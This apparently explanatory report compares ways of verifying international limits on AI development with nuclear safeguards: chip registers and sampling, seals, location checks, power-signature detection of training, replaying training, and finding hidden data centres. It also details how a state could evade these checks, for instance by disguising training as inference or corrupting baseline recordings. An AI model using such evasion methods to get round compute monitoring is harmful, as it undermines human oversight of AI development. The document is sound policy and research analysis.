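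Governments still argue about these sums. During the talks on the Additional Protocol, developing countries worried that new inspections would take money from the IAEA's technical assistance. The American armed forces complained more about interruptions at their bases than about the cost of START I inspections, and New START's negotiators cut the number of inspections partly for that reason. They also kept an exchange of flight-test data because some senators insisted on it, although Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, considered it unnecessary for checking compliance.

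## Counting and watching AI chips with nuclear methods

To verify an agreement to limit AI development, inspectors would need something they can count. Chips are a better candidate than program code, training data or finished models, which a developer can copy and send abroad in minutes. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make them. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore usually start with hardware, much as nuclear inspectors start with the material that a bomb needs.

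*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments would have to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material. It favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to contain AI chips, and developers are learning to train one model across several smaller sites. The chips, however, are made in fewer than 20 factories, where inspectors could begin tracking them.

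### Chips and bomb material compared

| | Bomb material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Tens to thousands of chips, depending on the time available |
| Form | Often gas, liquid or powder | Separate items with serial numbers |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years |
| Traces | Radiation, and particles that can last for decades | None when switched off; heat and power use when running |
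| After use | Stays in the bomb | Free for other work |

Chips are easier to count than most nuclear material because they are separate items, like the fuel assemblies at a reactor, and not a bulk material like the plutonium solution in a reprocessing plant. If a register lists 100,000 chips and the racks hold 99,990, ten are missing, and the operator cannot blame measurement error.

But a missing chip is much harder to find. An AI chip on its circuit board fits in a rucksack, and a radiation detector at the gate would not detect it. From a distance, a room full of AI chips looks like any other computer room. If a government emptied a secret server room before inspectors arrived, the inspectors would find no traces like the uranium particles that survived the refit of Iran's Kalaye workshop.

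Chips also become obsolete, so a hidden stock loses value in a way that hidden plutonium does not. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen each year to about a third of what it was the year before. If a dangerous project needed 900 chips today, it might need 300 next year and 100 the year after. The IAEA has never had to lower its significant quantity of plutonium for a comparable reason.

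The last row of the table is the most awkward for inspectors. Plutonium put into a bomb is missing from the stock that inspectors count, but chips are still there after training a model. An operator could use declared chips for a banned training run and return them all to normal work before the next inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check what the chips do as well as count them all.

### What a state would declare

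Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. They drafted a full treaty to prevent this, with the United States and China in charge. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, but their draft shows how detailed the rules for hardware would have to be.

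The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. The ban on further training of existing models would start at 10²³. These limits are low enough to rule out the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

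To enforce the limits, the draft requires states to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022 that serves as the unit of account. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The main duties are:

- Within 120 days, each state finds all such groups and gathers them in declared facilities.
- By the same date, it submits a register with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the way they are connected. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
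- It gives 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move.
- It counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction.

Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, while a company with a few dozen chips might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours.

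The limit of 16 chips follows from the time that a training run takes:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If developers achieve half that rate, 16 chips need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger groups would reach the threshold much sooner, as the table shows, assuming they work just as efficiently.

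| Undeclared H100s | Time to reach the banned level |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

These times serve the same purpose as the IAEA's conversion times. A register that a state updates every 90 days would be far too slow to reveal the removal of 1,000 chips before they had finished a banned run. Inspectors would need cameras or other continuous monitoring to detect the removal in time. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because MIRI's researchers deliberately set the ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. A run ten times as large would take 1,000 chips four months.

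A state could also spread its chips over many small groups. The draft forbids splitting a group to avoid declaring it, and it treats chips as one group if they work together or have fast connections, but someone would still have to notice the split. Scher and colleagues think finding a site with 10,000 chips is relatively easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to become quite difficult below 100.

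A country's first declaration of its chips would be the weakest point, as it was for Iran's centrifuges. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that there were a few million high-performance AI chips and knew of no central record of their locations. Sales records, tax documents and interviews with data-centre technicians could help governments reconstruct one. But each government would run its own search, so it could leave out chips it wanted to hide.

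### From the factory to the rack

If inspectors tracked AI chips the way they tracked Iran's centrifuges, they would start at the factory that etches circuits onto silicon wafers. A different factory makes the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Other factories test the parts, join them in one package and build them into servers, which then go to a data centre.

The MIRI draft would require monitoring of all these steps and stop production wherever inspectors could not monitor it. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling chip-making machines would need unanimous approval from the governing council, because a country with its own factories could later leave the agreement and make chips unsupervised.

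The concentration of the industry would make AI chips easier to count and watch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Taiwan's disputed status need not keep inspectors out. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose copying that arrangement.

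Counting chips at the factory would involve some of the same uncertainty as nuclear accounting, because many chips come out defective. Suppose a factory makes a million chips a year and reports 300,000 as scrap. If only 280,000 were defective, the factory could divert 20,000 good ones and its totals would still add up. Inspectors would have to count the rejects, test a random sample of them and watch them being destroyed.

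Counting chips at the factory gate would not be enough either. CSIS reports an allegation that China's Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, the chips left a well-known factory as ordinary sales, and monitors at the gate would have counted them correctly. Someone would have discovered the deception only by following the chips to the buyer's racks.

### Checking serial numbers

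At a data centre, inspectors would choose serial numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to show them those chips. Baker takes this procedure from the AI researcher Yonadav Shavit. As with plutonium containers, the operator must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose.

An ordinary serial number is easy to forge, so inspectors would want an identity that is hard to copy. One option is a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. Another is a "physical unclonable function", which identifies each chip by measuring how tiny manufacturing differences affect its responses. Many AI chips already have some form of secure identity, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions would withstand a government that had the chip and a laboratory.

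Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips, and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is missing or swapped. The sampling formula for plutonium containers gives these numbers:

| Missing or swapped chips | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |

If a violation takes 1,000 chips, inspectors need to check a far smaller share of the chips than of the containers in the plutonium store, where a thief needed to empty only four. As algorithms improve, a violation takes fewer chips, so inspectors have to check more of them. If the number of chips needed fell by two-thirds each year, inspectors would need about 900 checks after one year and nearly 2,700 after two.

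The number of checks also grows with the size of the declared stock. If the 1,000 missing chips could be anywhere among five million, inspectors would have to check about 15,000. That is still fewer than the 26,000 seals the IAEA verified in 2023, although opening a server takes longer than looking at a seal.

AI chips often sit in groups of eight inside a server. Inspectors who open a whole server for each check would need far fewer visits to the racks if the missing chips were scattered, but not if an operator removed complete servers. Removing 125 servers would empty only 1 per cent of the 12,500 on site, and inspectors would still have to open about 300.

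These figures cover only the chips that a state declares. A government that registered 100,000 chips and kept another 20,000 in an unlisted warehouse would pass every check, just as Iraq passed nuclear inspections before 1991 while hiding a weapons program.

### Seals, cameras and gates

To monitor server racks between visits, inspectors could seal them and point cameras at them. A seal on a rack would have the same purpose as one on a plutonium container, but it would rarely stay closed for long, because chips fail and technicians have to replace them. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips failed each month, staff would have to open sealed racks up to 1,000 times a month. Electronic seals, which some nuclear plants use, could record each opening. Inspectors would also have to keep the removed chips, since an obvious way to steal a chip would be to label it broken.

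Cameras could cover those repairs. Data centres generally have cameras already, so the main change would be to let inspectors install their own or see the existing footage. The cameras would need to show whether someone adds, removes or alters a chip, but not what is on a technician's screen.

Power use provides a rough check on the total number of chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. An extra 1,000 undeclared chips would add only 1.3 megawatts, which could easily be lost in the normal variation of a busy site. The method is better at detecting large additions, and it is less reliable if old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers, share a building. Under the MIRI draft, states would therefore keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can.

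Joint control of the gates would be harder than at Votkinsk, because an employee could carry a chip out in a bag. Large thefts would still be easy to notice. A thousand chips in their servers weigh roughly 16 tonnes, and inspectors could compare every outgoing lorry with the 14-day notices. Removing 1,000 chips by hand would take, for example, 100 employees each smuggling out one a week for ten weeks, and an X-ray machine at the staff entrance would probably detect some of the chips.

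Staffing would limit this method more than technology would. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though many may have few AI chips. A team of 30 at each, as at Votkinsk, would require 15,000 people, more than 50 times the number of IAEA inspectors. If states moved their chips into 50 sites, 1,500 people would be enough. But concentrating the chips would also make them easier to attack or sabotage, so a government might resist doing so.

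### How soon the methods could work

Scher and Thiergart rate each method for technical feasibility and estimate how long governments would need to design it and put it into use.

| Method | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | State declarations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking their identity | Routine inspections | High | Under 1 year |
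| Inspecting and monitoring chip factories | Monitoring of centrifuge workshops | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of fences and gates | Portal monitoring | High | Under 2 years |
| Seals or packaging that reveal tampering | IAEA seals | High | 1–5 years |
| Enclosures that destroy the chip if opened | None | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Location checks over a network | None | High | 2–4 years |

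"High" means only that they know of no major technical obstacle. They assume a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 when estimating the times, and they describe their assumptions as very optimistic and most of the ratings as quick estimates. The ratings are more convincing for registers and inspections, which have been used in nuclear verification for decades, than for new hardware.

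They were most hopeful about a small secure processor that would sit next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof box. It could confirm the chip's location or restrict its use, and technicians could fit it to chips already in service. They thought a version for location checks would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. A year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and still expected robust ones to take two to five years. The two governments would also have to trust the box, as they would have to trust information barriers for warheads.

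### Baker's inspection scheme and its cost

Baker had already sketched a complete system in 2023, based mainly on methods nuclear inspectors had used. It starts from the ways a state might cheat and proposes several checks against each.

| How a state might cheat | How inspectors might notice |
|---|---|
| A known factory under-reports its output | Instruments on the machines, purchase records, gate monitoring |
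| A secret factory makes chips | Satellites, sales records for chip-making machines, challenge inspections |
| Chips disappear from a data centre or a lorry | Random serial-number checks, cameras |
| An owner only pretends to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction site |
| A data centre has more chips than it declared | Counts in server rooms, searches of other rooms, comparison with building plans |
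| Someone alters declared chips | Close examination of a random sample, cameras, informants |

Some details come directly from nuclear safeguards. Data centres would have to keep each new chip for a minimum period, so that an operator could not claim to have just shipped the chip inspectors wanted to see. During a search, inspectors would watch the exits in case staff moved undeclared chips from room to room ahead of them.

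Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. It may be less reliable than the number of layers suggests, because the layers can fail together. A government that controlled the building, the staff and the power supply could interfere with cameras and falsify records at the same time.

The cost estimate assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 chips for a year. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting that many, inspectors would have to examine about 0.023 per cent of all AI chips each year, however many chips there were. Baker assumed that each examination would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and that AI chips produced the entire output of the world economy, which greatly exaggerates the loss. The result was

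0.023% × 100 ÷ 365 = 0.006% of world output

For nuclear power stations, the corresponding loss was 0.002 per cent. Baker also compared the number of visits. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year at the time, and estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. Baker concluded that AI inspections would cost less than nuclear ones or roughly the same, where "roughly the same" meant anything under ten times as much.

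The industry has changed a great deal since Baker's calculations. Baker's benchmark was Google's PaLM model, which had trained on about 6,000 chips for two months. By 2025, Scher and colleagues were writing about data centres with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. At the 2024 rate of power use, 100,000 H100s draw 130 megawatts, while the 10,000 in Baker's example would draw 13. Baker's calculations covered totals of 600,000 chips or more, and the real number had reached the low millions by late 2024. For one calculation, Baker assumed a deliberately low price of $1,000 a chip, whereas the MIRI draft's figure for 2025 comes to about $31,000.

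More chips do not undermine the estimate, because Baker's formula already allowed for billions. Higher chip prices matter more, because owners lose more money when their chips stand idle. At the site with 100,000 chips, 300 checks that each stopped 100 chips for a day would use up less than 0.1 per cent of the year's computing, and 2,950 checks would use up about 0.8 per cent. An operator would notice the larger loss but could tolerate it.

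The result depends much more on how many chips count as a violation. Under the MIRI draft, 32 H100s could cross the banned threshold in a year. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 32 chips by sampling alone, inspectors would have to examine about 7 per cent of the world's AI chips every year, about 300 times as many as Baker assumed. An agreement with such a low limit would have to rely mainly on seals, cameras and secure hardware. Baker's figure is still reasonable for an agreement that covers only very large projects.

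### Location checks in law and in practice

The United States is already trying to track some chips, though its aim is to enforce its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers have moved such chips there through other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the research group C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. The group also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation in Singapore and the United States. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has "counted every one" of its chips there, but outsiders have no way to check the count.

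Most proposals for remote tracking rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but to make it seem closer, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another machine near the server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s. A demonstration shows that the timing works, but not how well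 the key would survive an attack by a state.

Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is software that customers install on their servers. It estimates a chip's location partly from network delays. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that it sends basic information about chips and servers to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, and that it is neither a GPS tracker nor a remote off switch. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but has not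 disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

This may help against a dishonest reseller. It would be weak evidence against a government, which could control the servers that run the software.

A legal duty to track chips is still a proposal. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the commerce secretary 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export, according to the text in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Manufacturers would have to report suspected diversions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December the bill was still pending, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia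 faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location function could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that limits what a chip can do. That addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but even a harmless function can contain errors that attackers could exploit. The risk depends on the design, and a function that only signs a short message is easier to check for such errors than one that can control the chip.

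Congress is also considering paying people who report illegal exports. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

All these measures let one country check where its exports go. The Chip Security Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips made by Chinese companies, and Nvidia's new requirement applies only to its foreign customers. China would have little reason to accept either as verification of an agreement meant to bind both countries.

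## Checking what AI chips are used for, and finding hidden ones

A count of AI chips cannot show whether the operator used them to train a model that reads medical scans or one that an agreement prohibits. It also misses any chips the state never declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It sets out four claims that inspectors would have to check: that the operator's account of its work is true, that this work follows the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips. A regime is only about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a cheat would target that one.

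### Telling training from everyday use

Inference means running a trained model to answer users' requests. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models while stopping most new training, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training.

Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, because after each training step they combine their corrections to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Chips that run a finished model mostly receive questions and send back text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out of it.

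If a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes up two bytes, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. A connection limited to one megabyte a second would take more than two days to carry that, but it could carry over 100,000 words of text a second. Inspectors would have to check the cables and switches but would not need to see any code.

Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. But developers are learning to train with less communication. If they compressed the 200 gigabytes a hundredfold, an exchange would take about half an hour. The limit also doesn't stop training inside a group. A group of 128 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about three months, though it would need about 250 years for a run of 10²⁷. Bandwidth limits therefore suit an agreement that bans only the very largest runs.

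### Measuring the current

Training and inference also draw electricity in different patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current-sensing coil to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of ordinary computing. Their software separated training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models not used to develop it. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights.

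*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, each against a detector prepared with the other disguises. The detector caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which diluted a light form of training with other work, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. A second test, which looked for each update of the weights, raised that to at least 98 per cent.

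Inspectors cannot anticipate every way of disguising training, so Kimpson recorded only permitted work on an Nvidia H200 and had software flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if every chip at a 100,000-chip site produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. The test also used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adjusted the disguise.

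An operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that are used to set the alarm threshold, much as a country could present a fake reference warhead. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, and the monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely. It still flagged undisguised training more than 99 per cent of the time, so inspectors who tested it only with undisguised training would have concluded that it worked.

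Even a perfect sensor of this kind could show only that a chip was training a model. To tell the medical model from the prohibited one, inspectors need to know what went into the training.

### Repeating part of the work

Yonadav Shavit, whose method of checking serial numbers Baker adopted, proposed in 2023 that chips log short codes calculated from a model's weights during training. The developer would keep the training data, the program and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors would read the logs from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the matching records. They would then rerun a few segments of the training to check that each leads from one saved copy to the next.

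Suppose a training run has 10,000 such stretches and the developer has lied about 5 per cent of them. If inspectors repeat 60 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch, while using only 0.6 per cent of the original run's computing. They may not get exactly the same numbers, though, so they would have to accept an approximate match. Baker and colleagues note that a developer might use this leeway to pass off results it never computed, and that nobody yet has a complete set of tests against such fakes.

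Repeating the work also cannot show that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would have to compare the total hours the declared work needed with the hours the chips were busy, which they could estimate from power use. An operator could exaggerate how long the declared work took, so inspectors would also need to know how fast it should have run.

How accurate these accounts must be depends on the size of the training runs the rule bans. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 280,000 of them at the speed assumed earlier. If inspectors could not explain 1 per cent of the month's chip-hours, those hours would be enough for two banned runs. By contrast, 5,000 chips working for three months would use 5 per cent of the site's chip-hours over that period, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. Baker and colleagues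 accept that the sensors could miss smaller projects because of their margin of error.

### Chips that report on themselves

The best place to monitor a chip's work is on the chip itself. Many AI chips already have some version of secure boot, a feature meant to ensure that they start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each finished model, recording the code and data that produced it. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The partners were cooperating, so the pilot did not test whether the feature could withstand a hostile government.

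The security record of such features is discouraging. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The American or Chinese government would also have to trust features designed by the other country's companies.

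Separate monitoring devices would avoid part of this problem, because the two sides could design them together and attach them to chips already in use. The devices could tap the cables between servers and compare the traffic with the declared work. But some of the most revealing traffic passes through connections packaged with the chips, and manufacturers would have to redesign those connections before anyone could tap them. Encrypted traffic would be useless to inspectors unless the operator shared the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of how a cluster was used when the two sides have no processor that they both trust. It does not explain how to judge whether the work was permitted.

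### The secure room

Tests on a company's code and model would expose its most valuable secrets, so the two sides need a secure place to run them. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" of computers that the inspecting side would supply and operate in an inner room. The host would control an outer room, block radio signals, limit the cables and search people for storage devices as they left. The cluster would receive the model and its training records and release only an agreed answer, such as whether the training stayed below the limit.

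An information barrier for warheads divides control in a similar way, but it only has to repeat one fixed measurement, whereas the trusted cluster would have to run whatever software the next generation of models needed. Designing fixed tests would require a lot of foresight. Human auditors could adapt, but they would remember what they saw. Another AI system could do the auditing and have its memory wiped afterwards, if both sides could agree that it was reliable. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed building clusters that both sides could secure among the unsolved problems.

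Their six layers of verification combine these methods with evidence from people. Each layer could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a model | Similar features have failed under attack |
| Taps on the network | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
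| Power and other sensors, with repeated work | Computing that the declarations do not explain | Imprecise; methods incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the operator's account | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check it |

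Little money had gone into the technical layers. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure devices attached to AI chips, less than 3 per cent of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification in a year. Funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for 2025. The layers also depend on each other more than one might expect from their number, since staff may be the only people who notice that someone has altered a sensor.

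### How small a site can be and still be visible

The technical checks work only on data centres that inspectors have found. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they pay more attention to monitoring declared chips than to finding hidden ones. It then examines how detection gets harder for smaller sites. The table combines its findings with the time each site would need for a banned run, calculated as in the previous section.

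| H100s | Power | What an outsider might notice | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large power supply and cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
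| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | Over 300 years |

Cooling equipment makes larger data centres easier to identify, because a 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In a test, an automatic classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not think inspectors could rule out even a site with 100,000 chips if a government put the cooling underground or disguised the building as a factory.

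Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most offices, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. At 0.1 megawatts, the site would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

How quickly a hidden site could break an agreement therefore depends heavily on the threshold. If an agreement banned only runs above 10²⁷ operations, as two of the eight proposals would, a site with 1,000 chips would need decades to exceed the limit at today's speeds. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, it would need 12 days. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and the same site could then reach it in 12 days.

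### Sales records and people who know

Sales records can reveal chips in buildings that satellites cannot distinguish from others. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the total, so Epoch AI often knew who owned chips but not where they were. Of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to an owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

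If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. The search would therefore be hardest at the start, when they had the least experience.

A secret data centre also needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom could reveal it. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 95 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. The real chances would probably be lower, because a government would choose its most loyal staff. It may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more engineering work.

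Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should regularly meet employees in person, so that an employer could not easily tell who had reported something. Governments could also offer rewards for reporting and let staff see part of what their employer had declared. These programmes need no new technology and could start quickly. But reporting would be much riskier for a worker in a country that punishes disclosure than for one with a lawyer and a free press.

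### A visit to a suspect data centre

Suppose power records and deliveries of cooling equipment point to an undeclared warehouse that could hold 1,000 AI chips. The government says it is an army computer centre with no AI chips. Inspectors ask for access and arrive 24 hours later.

In that time, the army could drive away about 16 tonnes of servers, but it would struggle to remove the transformers and chillers without anyone noticing. Before the inspectors enter, staff turn off the screens and cover labels that identify military units. The inspectors then choose racks at random, ask staff to open the servers, and read the model and serial number of each processor. They compare the number of machines with the building's power and cooling capacity.

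If the agreement bans undeclared chips outright, managed access could work well, because the inspectors do not have to find out what the chips computed and the army can keep its data secret. If the inspectors find no AI chips but ten times as much cooling as the remaining machines need, they have good reason to ask more questions but no proof.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but inspectors can measure how close uranium is to weapon grade. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that physical measurements of this kind can settle arguments between experts. They see no comparable test that would show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. A limit on the number of operations used to train a model gives inspectors something to check, but that number is only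 a rough guide to danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of this kind may fail to achieve its purpose even if inspectors verify it perfectly.

A finished model can also be copied. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who discover a diversion of plutonium late may still be able to recover the metal, but after discovering a training run late, they can never be sure they have found every copy. They would therefore have to notice the run before it finished, or prevent the weights from leaving a closely monitored building. Inspectors could still look for the many chips needed to serve millions of users, but a criminal or an intelligence service might do serious harm with only a few.

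The amount of compute needed for a given AI capability falls over time, which also has no close nuclear equivalent. Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement probably can't hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They think verification would instead let governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Scher and colleagues want to slow the fall in compute needs by banning research into better algorithms, and to check the ban with interviews and whistleblowers. The JCPOA's ban on computer modelling of nuclear explosions was similarly hard to check.

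Distributed training makes the problem worse, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. If developers eventually learn to train dangerous models on thousands of home computers, tracking AI chips will no longer be enough, and governments would have to rely mainly on reports from people who knew about the project.

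The technology also changes faster than treaties do. The procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Negotiators could let a technical body revise the thresholds and inspection methods without a new treaty. But governments would then have to accept rules they had not yet seen, and they could argue over each revision.

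Pay is an easier problem. IAEA inspectors earn at most about $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Paying 270 AI inspectors, roughly as many as the IAEA has, $1 million each would cost $270 million a year. That is nearly twice the IAEA's verification budget, but modest for an industry whose largest projects cost billions. Most inspectors would not need a senior engineer's skills, since a technician can check serial numbers and seals. The experts who design and interpret the tests would be harder to keep, especially if their service were limited, as it is for chemical weapons inspectors, who may serve only seven years.

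### How intrusive would inspections have to be?

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large AI projects through several independent layers of checks, if they invest in research, pilot projects and attempts to break the equipment. They expect that until then a determined state could get around most of the technical checks. Scher and Thiergart, at MIRI, are less willing to wait, and argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Under the MIRI draft, verification would begin with inspectors having continuing physical access to the chips.

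The permanent American team at Votkinsk and the daily access to Iran's enrichment plants provide some support for MIRI's approach. But neither arrangement let a rival's own officials work inside a country's most sensitive plants, whereas MIRI's plan would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's data centres.

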